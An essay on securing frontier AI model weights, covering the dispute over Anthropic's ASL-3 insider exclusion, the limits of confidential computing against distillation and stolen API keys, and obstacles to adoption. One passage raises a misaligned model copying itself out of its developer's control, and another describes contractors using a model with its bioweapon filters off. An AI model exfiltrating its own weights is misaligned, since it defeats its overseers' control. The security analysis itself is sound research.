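Anthropic serves Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build their own AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its RSP.

The version then in force listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Claude was available in many of the three companies' cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that its weights were stored in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of those companies could give a team physical access to the servers and have someone alter the access logs. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and he took Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs as evidence that most data centres lacked the necessary protections.

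Anthropic staff replied in the comments. Clinton wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky said that the policy excluded this threat. Anthropic had amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 standard, and Karnofsky understood that term to include some people at cloud partners. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability.

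Habryka answered that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own staff. On that reading, the exclusion would cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 on the broader reading. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported his position. He expected fewer excluded people at partner companies than at Anthropic.

The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the policy used different words. Under his narrower definition, a data-centre manager who can reach a server but has no permission to see the weights would not be among the insiders ASL-3 excludes, so Anthropic would have to be able to stop that manager to meet the standard. Karnofsky guessed that the manager would find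 it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he was not confident.

Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording, because the policy listed internal employees and corporate espionage teams as separate groups. The claim that the weights would be easy to extract is less certain, because it relies on what ordinary data centres usually do, and Anthropic may have arranged something different with its partners. Clinton's assurance is equally hard to check, since he gave no details. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would try to extract the weights within a year at about 6%.

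Confidential mode would settle only part of this dispute. It would stop a cloud administrator from copying the weights out of a running server's memory by ordinary means, but Habryka's scenario also gives the thieves unlimited physical access, which chip makers do not promise to protect against.

Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the rewritten policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the meaning of that standard still matters to anyone relying on the commitment.

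### Losses that a TEE cannot prevent

Even perfect hardware would leave several ways to take a model or its abilities. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy has different weights but can gain much of the original's skill. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attacks. A TEE does not prevent it, because the TEE has to release the model's answers and cannot determine how the recipient will use them.

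On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters later reported that a US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

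Developers have to detect distillation from patterns of use. RAND recommends looking for unusual volumes of queries, both from one user over many short sessions and across all users, and blocking the accounts responsible. If a developer uses confidential computing to hide prompts from itself, it can still count requests but may have trouble judging their purpose, which can make distillation harder to catch unless the monitoring also runs inside the TEE.

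An attacker can also use a model without copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's API. The access route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. Nobody took any weights, and a TEE would not have blocked the requests, because they came with a valid key.

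Staff who can change the approved code pose a more direct threat to the weights, because attestation passes any version they approve, including one that leaks the weights. RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code from SL3 upwards. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that a thief who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. It also recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. These rules make a TEE more trustworthy, but they depend on honest and attentive reviewers.

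Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to guard against the most capable states, and suggest that governments may have to help. They also consider AI models a possible insider threat, because a misaligned model might try to copy itself out. A developer that lets a model write or review the code that handles that model's weights would have to consider this risk before approving the code.

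Training and research also expose the weights, because both need more access than a program that only returns answers provides. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate way for weights to be stolen. A developer could run every public server in confidential mode and still have its weights stolen from a researcher's poorly protected copy.

The methods that make AI systems better are even harder to confine, because they exist in source code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A rival that learns them may be able to train a comparable model without stealing any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them.

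### Reasons for slow adoption

The hardware has only recently become suitable. In a 2024 article on RAND's study, SecurityWeek wrote that developers might need five years to implement the necessary measures, including hardware that decrypts weights for use but never releases them. Developers could not protect a model spread across several NVIDIA GPUs in this way until NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode became available in 2025.

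Speed is another obstacle. Confidential computing can cut the throughput of standard software on Blackwell GPUs by a quarter or more, so developers that serve many users would have to buy more GPUs or keep adapting and reviewing their software.

Some developers also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, so NVIDIA's confidential mode could protect only some of the machines that hold Claude's weights. A thief needs only one complete copy and would look for it on the least protected machines.

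A developer with limited security staff may reasonably fix simpler weaknesses first. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of its work on isolated networks by four and a half months to strengthen many ordinary defences, which it expected to do more for safety. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow researchers down or make collaboration harder. Full confidential computing for research would do both, because staff could no longer inspect a model's weights freely.

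Developers also disagree with their critics about which attackers matter now. In the exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky said his main concern about models at that level was individuals or small groups of terrorists. He did not think theft by a cloud partner would add much to that danger, though he acknowledged that it could with more capable models. A company that takes this view has little reason to pay for protection against the executives of its cloud suppliers.

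The balance may change as developers build their own data centres. Anthropic said it set new goals on physical and platform security because it increasingly uses its own sites and bare-metal servers. A developer that owns its data centre no longer has to hide its weights from an outside operator, which removes one of the main reasons for using confidential computing, though its own administrators remain a threat.

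Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to earn more by automating AI research inside the company than by serving customers. If so, developers would most need to protect training and research, where confidential computing is least developed and slows the work most.
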